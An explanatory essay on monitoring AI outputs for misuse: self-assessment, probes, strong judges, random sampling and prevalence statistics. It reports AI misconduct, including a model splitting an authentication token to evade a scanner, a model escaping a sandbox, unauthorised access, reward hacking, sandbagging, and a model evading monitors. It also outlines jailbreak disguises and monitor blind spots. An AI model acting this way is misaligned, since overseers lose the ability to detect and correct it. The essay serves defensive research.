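A probe returns a number, but staff who act on a flag would also like to know what kind of harm it concerns and how urgent it is. A language model can provide this information, but a separate one has to process the whole conversation first.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoids processing the conversation a second time. While Claude is replying, the system stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it can add the next token without reprocessing the earlier ones. After the reply, the system appends a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused, and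 gives a one-sentence reason. Since the conversation is already in the cache, the extra work is limited to processing the instruction and generating a few tokens of output.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that this adds less than 2% to the computation on real traffic. That is far more than a probe adds, but far less than the quarter that some separate classifiers add. The user never sees the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

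Claude needed two stages of training for this, according to the same account. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. The training counted errors only in the assessment, not the rest of the conversation, so that Claude wouldn't learn to imitate users' harmful requests. In the second, Claude practised in simulated settings and earned rewards for six things, including a valid format, the right category of harm and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

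On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. In a test of four models, recall at the same false positive rate ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, according to 凤凰网. A company that runs a small model would therefore gain little from self-assessment.

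Anthropic also removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data, and recall on those harms barely dropped. For fraud, it stayed above 80%. This is an advantage over a probe, which learns only from its labels.

Even with a false positive rate of 1%, reviewers couldn't keep up if they looked at every flag. Anthropic groups the flags by organisation each night and sends its safety staff the accounts with several high-risk flags in a day. Grouping works best when the monitor checks every exchange. In an account with 50 exchanges, five of them harmful, self-assessment with 78% recall would flag about four of the five. If false flags fell at random, only about one in 600 harmless accounts of the same size would collect four or more. They aren't quite random, since a security researcher's questions will set off the monitor repeatedly. A strong judge that read a random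 1% of exchanges would most likely see none of the five harmful ones.

Some of the successes reported for self-assessment are weaker evidence for reading every output. For example, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one business customer, and Anthropic passed the evidence to the American clearing house for such cases. Those violations were clearly worth finding, but a judge reading a random 1% of the same traffic would have found about a thousand of them.

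### Agreement with a stronger classifier is not recall

The 78% measures how often self-assessment agrees with another AI system, so we can't tell from that figure alone what share of truly harmful conversations self-assessment catches.

The gap could be large. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them, along with 20 harmless ones. Self-assessment flags 78 of the 100 conversations that the classifier flagged. Between 58 and 78 of these are harmful, depending on how many of the classifier's 20 false flags it repeated. Self-assessment could also have caught anywhere from none to all of the 20 harmful conversations that the classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 58% to 98%.

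There is some reason to expect the lower part of that range. Claude learned the task by imitating a stronger model's assessments, and a model trained this way tends to miss what the stronger model misses. If the classifier used for scoring misses similar things, the test can't reveal these errors.

The false positive rate has the same weakness, but here it may make self-assessment look worse than it is. When self-assessment flags a harmful conversation that the stronger classifier missed, the test counts the flag as a false positive. Self-assessment evidently does catch harm that some monitors miss. Zhang and colleagues report that since it came into use in June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. That is good evidence that self-assessment adds something, but it doesn't help estimate how much harm remains unseen, because misuse that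 every monitor missed isn't counted.

Part of the test by Kramár and colleagues provides stronger evidence than the rest. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled the short attacks and the harmless questions that resemble attacks, so the miss rates on those prompts measure the probe against human judgment. The researchers still suspect that some labels are wrong, and real attackers may not write the way the experts expected.

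### Looking for what the text leaves out

So far the cheap monitor has been a substitute for a more expensive judge that reads the text. Some researchers go further and claim that probes can detect things a reader of the text would miss, however much was spent on the reading.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's researchers have become more concerned about relying on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write out less of their reasoning, a judge has less to read. Self-assessment may not help much against misconduct either, because a model that hides its misconduct could also leave it out of its assessment.

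Goodfire has applied probes to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three common tests for agents. Those rates depend on a broad definition, whose examples include reasoning about hidden tests as well as copying a remembered solution after being told not to.

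Goodfire looked for an internal sign of this behaviour using simple made-up examples of code and a method called difference in means. The method averages the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction, d. The score for new activations h is d·h. The researchers then looked for internet text that scored highly. One passage was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an AI system that hid information in its images to cheat at making maps. Neither passage is about an agent cheating on code, which suggests that the direction represents something like the general idea of gaming a measure.

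Goodfire says its probes catch reward hacking that monitors of written reasoning miss, and that they generalize well beyond their training data. It also claims they cut the cost of monitoring a million exchanges from about $200,000 to $185. The higher figure is 20 cents per exchange, which is a lot for a judge. Compared with a judge that cost one cent per exchange, the probes would be about 54 times cheaper, not the more than 1,000 times implied by Goodfire's figures.

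Goodfire has a commercial interest in all of these results. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes the company as backed by Anthropic, so two of the biggest potential buyers of such monitors have either backed Goodfire or explored buying it.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (October 2026) provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. It studies agents that can be recruited into leaking a secret, using a probe that reads the activations at the last token of the agent's input, before the agent has written anything. The researchers trained the probe on five scenarios and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. On OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the probe did far better than monitors that read the agent's private reasoning. One of those monitors was GPT-5-nano, a small model, so a stronger judge might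 have narrowed the gap.

A higher false positive rate is also acceptable when monitoring for reward hacking, because cheating can be common during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe adapted from Kramár and colleagues to monitor models during training, with a threshold set for a false positive rate of 5%. That rate would be far too high for ordinary chat traffic, where violations are rare and most flags would be false. But if half of 1,000 training runs involve cheating and the probe catches 80% of those, it raises 400 true flags and 25 false ones, so 94% of its flags are correct.

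When cheating is that common, a developer could learn about it from a few dozen runs picked at random. Putting a probe on every run also lets the developer act on each one, by pausing it before the model earns a reward for cheating or by repairing the faulty task that led to the cheating.

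## The case for a strong monitor on every output

The argument for using a strong model to check every output is that weak models are worse at spotting subtle harm. A cheap, weak monitor would catch crude attacks but miss clever ones, which are often the ones that matter.

In 2026, an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods was working on a problem when it found that other systems had submitted solutions privately. It tried to get them out of the evaluation server, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token in two, disguised both halves and joined them only when its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that each step in such a sequence can look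 acceptable even when the outcome isn't.

OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can stop a session for the user to review. Staff then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating was partly due to luck.

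The token case is weaker evidence for an expensive judge than it appears. The model wrote openly, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around the scanner. The scanner failed because it only matched patterns, and a fairly modest language model that read those comments might have caught it.

### General models against specialised products

AI researchers use the phrase "the bitter lesson" for the finding that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, extends this to monitors. In early 2025, CeSIA's researchers built a benchmark called BELLS with 990 plainly worded prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful. They added more than 5,000 versions disguised with encodings such as base64, fictional stories, or attacks that another program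 generated.

They gave these prompts to five specialised products, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, and to general models such as Claude 3.5 and Grok 2, which were told little more than to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The general models did better than all the products. On plain questions about weapons of mass destruction or hacking, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught nothing in some categories. LLM Guard did well against some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught none of the prompts in base64, a very simple encoding. Some products flagged anything inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

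NVIDIA's NeMo did best of the five products. It works by prompting a general model, in this case the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter moderation model, was run only on the plainly worded part of the test and did worse there than every general model.

Some of these failures were on tasks the products weren't designed for. Prompt Guard looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions, so it isn't meant to catch a plain question about bombs. BELLS also left out Anthropic's classifiers because they aren't public. It is therefore good evidence that narrowly trained monitors fail on unfamiliar harm, but it doesn't test a cheap monitor trained on broad data.

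The benchmark's ranking is also a poor guide to performance on live traffic. Half of the BELLS score depends on the false positive rate for plain harmless prompts, a quarter depends on recall for plain attacks, and a quarter on recall for disguised ones. One percentage point of false positives counts as much as one point of recall on both kinds of attack, although the false positives matter far more when harm is rare.

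The study's most useful result may be that models often don't act on their own judgement of whether a prompt is harmful. The researchers compared each model's verdict on a prompt with its response to that prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, either answering one it called harmful or refusing one it called benign. Mistral Large and Grok-2 were inconsistent on more than half. So a separate check is worth having even if the same model writes and checks the reply.

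That check roughly doubles the computing bill if the judge starts from scratch, a tradeoff the researchers say is worth considering. Anthropic's self-assessment, described earlier, avoids most of that cost, and its recall was far higher on the largest model tested than on the smallest. This supports the claim that detection needs capability but weakens the claim that it needs a large budget, because the monitor uses capability the developer has already paid for.

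### Giving the monitor more time to think

A developer can also make a judge stronger by letting it reason for longer. To find out how much this helps, a study from OpenAI needed cases where the right answer was known. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, constructed three kinds:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, they tell a model that it won't be deployed if it turns out to know a lot about cybersecurity, and check whether it starts getting questions wrong. The monitor has to work out that the warning was the reason.
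- In a process test, a problem has only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a particular theorem. If the model's answer is right, the monitor should find signs of one of those routes.
- In an outcome test, the model gets a task such as a coding problem with no honest solution. If its program passes the tests anyway, it must have cheated.

The score is recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly clears. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

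Giving a weak monitor more computation improved its score when it monitored a strong agent. The extra computation helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Even GPT-5 Thinking, reasoning at high effort, did only moderately well as a monitor when it saw just the agent's actions and final answers. It did much better with the chain of thought alone, and generally best with everything.

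Guan and colleagues conclude that where monitors have access only to actions or short reasoning, developers may be unable to use future systems safely unless monitors become far more capable. This is close to the case for a strong monitor on every output, but their results also suggest other ways to spend the money. A developer can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length, which gives the monitor more to read but slightly reduces ability and takes some extra computation. The developer can also ask the model follow-up questions and give the monitor the reasoning behind the answers.

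When harm is rare, the score can favor a monitor that raises far more false flags. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.81, slightly more than the 0.80 for one with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. On a million outputs with 100 harmful ones, the higher-scoring monitor would catch ten more harmful outputs and raise about 99,000 more false flags. A busy service might not be able to use it.

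### OpenAI's tests on recorded incidents

By October 2026, OpenAI was testing its internal monitoring on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. It compared three versions of GPT-5.6 as the monitor, named Luna, Terra and Sol from least to most capable. Luna reportedly marked 20.4% of the incidents as urgent, Terra 63.4% and Sol 79.6%. At two looser levels of severity, the system reportedly caught 90.3% and 91.4%.

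The smallest number of incidents that could produce all five percentages is 93. If there were 93, the three models marked 19, 59 and 74 of them as urgent, and the looser levels caught 84 and 85, a difference of one incident. With that few incidents, Sol's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 87%.

The gap between Luna and Sol is still far too large to be chance, but some of it may not come from a difference in capability. OpenAI had tuned the prompt for Sol, and Luna might do better with instructions written for it. A model can also notice an incident but rate it as less than urgent. This probably explains some of Sol's misses, given how many more incidents the system caught at the looser levels. A wrong rating may be as bad as a miss when an agent could do damage within minutes, but it hardly matters if someone reads every alert the next morning.

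The test also can't measure how well Sol finds misconduct that has escaped every check so far, because it uses recorded incidents, which somebody or something had already noticed. The percentages measure only recall, so a monitor that marked everything as urgent would have scored 100%.

### What strong coverage has cost

| System | Reported cost | What the percentage is measured against |
|---|---:|---|
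| Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers | about 23% | The cost of running the guarded model |
| Anthropic's exchange classifier | about 50% more | The cost of the earlier classifiers |
| OpenAI's expanded monitoring, August 2026 | about 20% | The computing cost of the work it covers |

Anthropic's first system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% in automated tests. Anthropic has since replaced it with a system that costs less and refuses fewer requests.

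The prompt classifier had trouble with requests that were split into pieces. In one example, an attacker hid each word of a dangerous question in a separate function of a program, then asked the model to put the words together and answer in the same split-up format. Cunningham and colleagues responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together as the model writes the reply. The exchange classifier costs 50% more than the first system, so if the first system added 23% to the cost of a model, the exchange classifier would add about 35%.

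Paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. That is about half the rate, but the counts are so small that if both designs were equally secure, the newer one would still have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The time it took to break them fully is more encouraging. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions from the older system, after 27 hours of work on average. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

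The exchange classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, as the old prompt classifier had been. Most of the extra money went to having a model of that size read the replies too, in context, whereas a smaller model had previously read them on their own.

Weak monitors also do some good by forcing attackers to disguise what they want, because disguises make the model worse at its task. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The size of the drop varied between the two attacks, so a better disguise might impair the model less.

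OpenAI's 20% figure has a different scope from Anthropic's figures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the new system monitors only the riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. If that work used a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add about 2% to the company's total computing cost. OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for the monitoring.

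The expansion followed a breach in July, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. The 20% figure doesn't include that delay. It also doesn't isolate the effect of running a strong judge on every output, because by October the monitoring had several layers, starting with probes that use almost no compute.

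### Why cheaper models may not lower the overhead

The overhead of strong monitoring is a ratio, so falling prices won't necessarily make it affordable everywhere. If the judge and the model it watches both become ten times cheaper, a 20% overhead is still 20%.

The ratio of monitoring cost to production cost can even rise when models get cheaper. If an output costs five cents to produce and one cent to judge, the overhead is 20%. If a more efficient model cuts the production cost to one cent, but only the same judge is good enough to check it, the overhead rises to 100%. The mixture-of-experts agents mentioned earlier have this problem because they are so cheap to run.

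Overhead falls when a monitor gets cheaper faster than the model it guards. Anthropic did this by building its classifier on a newer small model and running it more efficiently. According to Cunningham and colleagues, that alone cut the cost of reading every exchange to a third of what the first exchange classifier cost, which would reduce the 35% overhead to about 12%. Anthropic then put an even cheaper classifier in front of this one. A developer can't count on similar savings if the harm it is looking for also becomes subtler.

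Lower prices still make full coverage a better purchase, even if the overhead percentage hasn't moved. In the running example, going from a cascade to a strong judge on every output cost about $270 per extra catch when a check cost one cent. At a tenth of a cent per check, it would cost about $27, while the harm prevented would be worth the same as before.

### Where a stronger monitor stops helping

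In the Gemini tests described earlier, upgrading the monitor from Flash Lite to Flash removed almost half of the weighted error, but upgrading again to Pro removed none. The best probes also beat Flash Lite, so a developer choosing between a probe and Flash Lite for that job should use the probe.

The January 2026 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a regular review of new papers, notes that existing jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every monitoring method in those tests.

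OpenAI's incidents were harder for weak models to catch, and the gains from using stronger models continued for longer. Going from Luna to Terra raised the share caught by 43 percentage points, and going from Terra to Sol raised it by another 16. Suppose a million trajectories contain 100 such incidents and, using invented prices, a check by Sol costs one unit and each model costs five times as much as the one below it. Each extra incident caught would then cost about 3,700 units with Terra and about 49,000 with Sol. At those prices, Sol is worth running on every trajectory only if a missed incident would be very expensive.

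Combining several strong judges also seems to improve detection modestly. When the CeSIA researchers had GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.5 vote on 100 prompts, detection rose from 90% for the best single model to 94%. If half of the prompts were harmful, the combined judges caught two more than the best single model, at roughly three times the cost of one judge.

Presenting the record better can partly make up for a weaker monitor. In hierarchical summarisation, a monitor summarises parts of a long trajectory and then judges the summaries. The September 2025 issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that this helped weaker models detect sabotage by stronger agents. On complex cases, however, they rated a random trajectory containing sabotage as more suspicious than a random harmless one only 87% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When sabotage is rare, false alarms from such a monitor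 would far outnumber real cases.

Spending more on a monitor also doesn't help if the evidence isn't in the text it reads. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the official safety report for OpenAI's model of that name, says Astra can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning and can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. A judge that sees only Astra's actions has the same limited view that GPT-5 Thinking had when it did only moderately well as a judge. For large-scale public use, OpenAI relies mainly on the model being well behaved. Its safety report, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, says the main value of this monitoring is greater visibility into misbehaviour.

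### Traffic that justifies the expense

Checking every output with a strong monitor makes most sense when cheap monitors perform poorly, mistakes have serious consequences and there isn't too much output to check. In the running example, if the harm is subtle enough to cut the cheap monitor's recall from 60% to 10%, each additional harmful output the strong monitor catches costs less than half as much, though still a lot.

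A company's own agents fit this description better than its public chatbot does, because they may have access to its code and research systems and they produce far less traffic than millions of customers. By March 2026, OpenAI was already using a strong monitor on its own agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking that read each session's tool use and internal reasoning after the session ended, and passed suspicious cases to people. Reading every exchange this closely is much harder to justify for a public service with billions of mostly harmless exchanges.

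## The case for judging a random sample in depth

Using a strong judge on a small random sample of outputs is a poor way to stop harm. In the running example, checking a random 2% of outputs catches about two of the 100 harmful ones.

Judging a random sample in depth makes it possible to estimate how many outputs are harmful. A cheap monitor's flags can't provide that estimate on their own, because a monitor that raised 60 correct flags might have missed 40 harmful outputs or 4,000. If the judge makes no mistakes, the share of harmful outputs in a random sample is, on average, the same as the share in all traffic.

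Random selection is also hard to evade. An attacker who finds a wording that a probe scores as harmless can reuse it, but nobody can predict which outputs will be judged, as long as the system picks them after they are generated. Judging every 500th output would cost the same as judging a random 1 in 500, but a user who worked out the pattern could avoid it. An attacker might still fool the judge on an output that is selected.

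### How many checks it takes to find something

If a share p of outputs are harmful, a single random check picks a harmless one with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent checks include at least one harmful output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when harm is rare.

| Prevalence | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
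|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 693,000 | about 3 million |

The judge can also miss harmful outputs in the sample. If it catches 90% of them, p becomes 0.9p in the formula, and the number of checks needed when one output in 10,000 is harmful rises from 30,000 to about 33,300.

The amount of traffic barely affects the chance that a random sample of a given size will find a problem. Thirty thousand checks are 3% of a million outputs and 0.003% of a billion, but the chance of finding an equally common problem is almost the same. At a cent per check, they cost $300, a small expense for a large service.

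A small random sample will probably miss very rare harm. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. A random sample of 0.2% of those transcripts, or 282, would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the three. Anthropic would have had to judge 63% of the transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

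Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had failed to gather. A random sample of the original 141,000 transcripts would also have missed it, because a sample can include only transcripts from the collection it is drawn from.

The formula also assumes the checks are independent, but harmful outputs often come in bunches. Suppose a developer draws 1,000 conversations of ten exchanges each and judges all 10,000 exchanges. If harmful conversations tend to be harmful throughout, the developer learns little more than it would from 1,000 separate exchanges. But if the developer draws single exchanges, the judge could miss a scheme like the 72-message theft described earlier, because it might see only a request to draft an email. For agents, it makes more sense to draw whole trajectories and count each one as a single check.

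### What it means to find nothing

If the judge reads 10,000 random outputs and finds no harm, the prevalence of harmful outputs could still be well above zero. By the rule of three, after n checks with no findings, we can be 95% confident that prevalence is below about 3/n. For 10,000 checks, that limit is 0.03%, or 300 harmful outputs in a million.

The rule comes from the formula above. At a prevalence of 3/n, the chance of finding nothing in n checks is about e⁻³, or 5%. Any higher prevalence would make a clean sample less likely.

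When the judge does find something, the developer can calculate an exact binomial interval, using a method that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The upper end of the 95% interval is the prevalence at which finding this few or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the prevalence at which finding this many or more would have a 2.5% chance. For 10,000 checks and a judge that makes no mistakes, the intervals are:

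| Harmful outputs found | Estimate per million | 95% interval per million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0–369 |
| 1 | 100 | 3–557 |
| 3 | 300 | 62–876 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 480–1,838 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8,143–12,150 |

The limit in the first row is 369 rather than 300 because the rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while these intervals split it between the two ends.

These intervals are wide because their precision depends on the number of harmful outputs in the sample, which is small when prevalence is low. In the running example, a sample of 20,000 would typically contain two harmful outputs. The developer could then conclude only that the million outputs include between 12 and 361 harmful ones.

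A more precise estimate takes many more checks. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the approximation n ≈ 1.96²p/h², where n is the number of checks, p is the prevalence and h is the margin of error on either side. To measure a prevalence of 1% to within a fifth of its value, a developer needs about 9,600 checks. For a prevalence of one in 10,000, it needs about 960,000, which is nearly every output in the running example. A developer could spread those checks over several months of traffic, but it would learn only the average prevalence for that period.

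Sampling measures common harm cheaply. For rare harm, a cheap sample gives only an upper limit and a rough estimate of how much there is, but that may be enough for a developer to know whether it has a hundred problems or ten thousand.

### Deciding from a sample whether to inspect everything

Factories faced a similar choice a century ago, because testing every part was expensive but testing none let bad batches through. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed a compromise that became known as acceptance sampling.

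An inspector draws n parts at random from a batch. If no more than c are defective, the batch passes. Otherwise, the inspector tests every remaining part and replaces the bad ones. Dodge and Romig chose n and c to minimize total testing while limiting the chance that a bad batch would pass.

A developer could treat each day's million outputs as a batch. Suppose it wants a day with 300 harmful outputs to pass no more than 5% of the time, and has a judge that makes no mistakes. It could judge 10,000 outputs and allow no harmful ones, or judge 21,000 and allow up to two. Both plans meet the target, but their costs on better days are very different:

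| Harmful outputs that day | Average checks, 10,000 sampled and none allowed | Average checks, 21,000 sampled and two allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 104,000 | 22,300 |
| 100 | 636,000 | 364,000 |

On a day with only ten harmful outputs, the smaller sample has a 9.5% chance of including one. Whenever it does, the developer has to judge the other 990,000 outputs. The larger sample almost never sets off a full inspection on such a day, so it costs about a fifth as much on average. But if 100 harmful outputs a day are normal, even the larger sample leads to a full inspection about 35% of the time. The developer would then do better to set a looser target or find a cheaper way to inspect everything.

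A factory inspector can replace a bad part before it ships, but by the time a chatbot's daily sample fails, users already have the replies. Checking all of that day's replies can still identify the accounts involved and show what the usual monitor misses.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. A real one with recall R and false positive rate F flags a share q of the sample, made up of true and false flags:

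q = pR + (1 − p)F

Solving for p gives an estimate of the true prevalence:

p = (q − F) / (R − F)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models used as judges.

It works well when bad behaviour is common. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well several models could find misconduct in records of agents at work. The best model caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do, with a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled trajectories involve sandbagging. The auditor would flag 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, so q is 12.5%. The formula gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 10%, which is the true rate in the sample.

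Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't good enough where nearly every case has to be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating average prevalence. The estimates are useful only when misconduct is fairly common. If one trajectory in 10,000 were bad, the same auditor would raise about 600 false flags for each true one, and no correction could make the estimate reliable. Two of the models they tried, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to assess the records. Refusals would bias a sample if they were more common for harmful outputs.

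The running example's strong judge is much more accurate, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, but its flags would still overstate prevalence. A sample of 30,000 outputs with a prevalence of one in 10,000 contains three harmful outputs. The judge flags 2.7 of them on average, plus 30 harmless ones. A developer that counted every flagged output as harmful would estimate prevalence at 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate.

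Subtracting the expected false flags fixes this on average but not in any particular sample. The number of flags will vary between samples by about six either way, which is twice the number of harmful outputs. In more than a quarter of samples, the judge will raise fewer than 30 flags, and the corrected prevalence will be negative.

The developer also has to know the false positive rate, F, very precisely. If F were actually 0.11% rather than an assumed 0.10%, the corrected estimate would be about twice the real prevalence. Measuring F to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 outputs that people had already confirmed to be harmless.

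Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studies reviews of scientific papers, uses 70 positive and 94 negative examples to calibrate a model that decides whether two review comments are similar. The model was wrong about three of the negatives, so the correction is valid only when the model flags at least 3.2% of pairs. Below that, the study sets the estimate to zero. This is reasonable for similar comments, which are common, but would be useless for measuring harm that occurs at a rate of 0.01%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. It estimated one false positive rate from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected results that used this rate fell below zero.

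*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to divide the labelling effort between positive and negative examples that narrows the interval. When harm is rare, most of the effort should go into harmless examples, because the false positive rate matters much more than recall.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator, R − F, is small, as it is for a weak judge. If a judge has 20% recall and a 10% false positive rate, R − F is 0.1, so any error in the flagged share becomes ten times as large in the estimate.

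### Reading the flags a second time

A person can remove the judge's false flags by reading the 33 or so outputs it flagged, which takes much less work than labelling 384,000 harmless ones. At five minutes each, this would take under three hours. The developer then divides the number of confirmed cases by nR, which in the example gives 2.7 / (30,000 × 0.9), or one in 10,000. The estimate is still rough because it rests on about three cases, but the judge's false positives no longer affect it. Acceptance sampling needs this second reading too, because otherwise a sample of 21,000 would contain about 21 false flags and nearly every day would fail.

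Anthropic's review of its contractors' chats shows how much a second reading can change a result. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company discovered its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of the same name, says Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the transcripts it still held. Leaving aside deliberate attack tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them, though the count alone would have suggested dozens of attempts to get help with biological weapons.

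A second reading can't recover harmful outputs that the judge passed as harmless. This is a serious problem for sampling, because its main attraction is that the developer doesn't have to trust a cheap monitor, yet the developer still has to trust the judge. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, the judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that were present. *Catching One in Five* estimates that if such a judge flagged 10% of an agent's turns, the true defect rate might be anywhere from 29% to 56%. This range is only illustrative, because the calculation applies a recall measured on kinds of defect to individual turns.

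If such a judge flags nothing, the developer learns very little. When the judge's recall R is known, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(nR) on the rate of harmful outputs, where n is the number of outputs checked. At a recall of 20%, 10,000 checks with no flags give a limit of 1,500 harmful outputs per million, compared with 300 for a judge that catches every harmful output. If the recall is unknown, the developer can't set an upper limit.

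People could look for harmful outputs the judge missed by reading a sample of what it passed, but in the running example it passes only ten harmful outputs in a million. They would have to read about 300,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one. So in practice a developer has to estimate recall from test cases with known answers and hope that real harm resembles them.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

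Social networks have sampled content this way for years. Reviewers used to label the samples by hand, which was so slow and expensive that the networks did it infrequently. Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, replaced most of this work with a language model that can also read images. Labelling now takes about a fifteenth of the time and costs less than a tenth as much, and the system has run daily for over a year.

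Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of views that went to forbidden content, so each post counts in proportion to its views. (An AI developer can usually count outputs instead, since most replies have one reader.) Each day the system samples posts, favouring those that many people saw or that existing classifiers rate as risky. The language model compares each sampled post with a written policy and gives a verdict and a short reason. The system then reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

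Pinterest uses the model to measure a new kind of violation only after the model's results agree closely enough with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Staff then keep checking the model against human labels. Dobi and colleagues pay particular attention to false positives, calculating that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of measured violations false.

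Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected prevalence figure on its internal dashboards. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. If the figure suddenly rises, then before anyone accepts that violations have increased, the system relabels the same posts and sends those that most affect the result to experts. The experts usually find that the false positives were borderline posts.

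Measured prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of violations users report, so Pinterest would get a different picture if it relied on complaints. One daily sample is also enough to compare countries or parts of the site, though smaller groups have wider margins of error. An AI developer could compare its products or models in the same way.

Pinterest keeps its real prevalence figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works for very rare violations. It removes posts through separate enforcement systems, not through the sample.

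### How AI developers use samples

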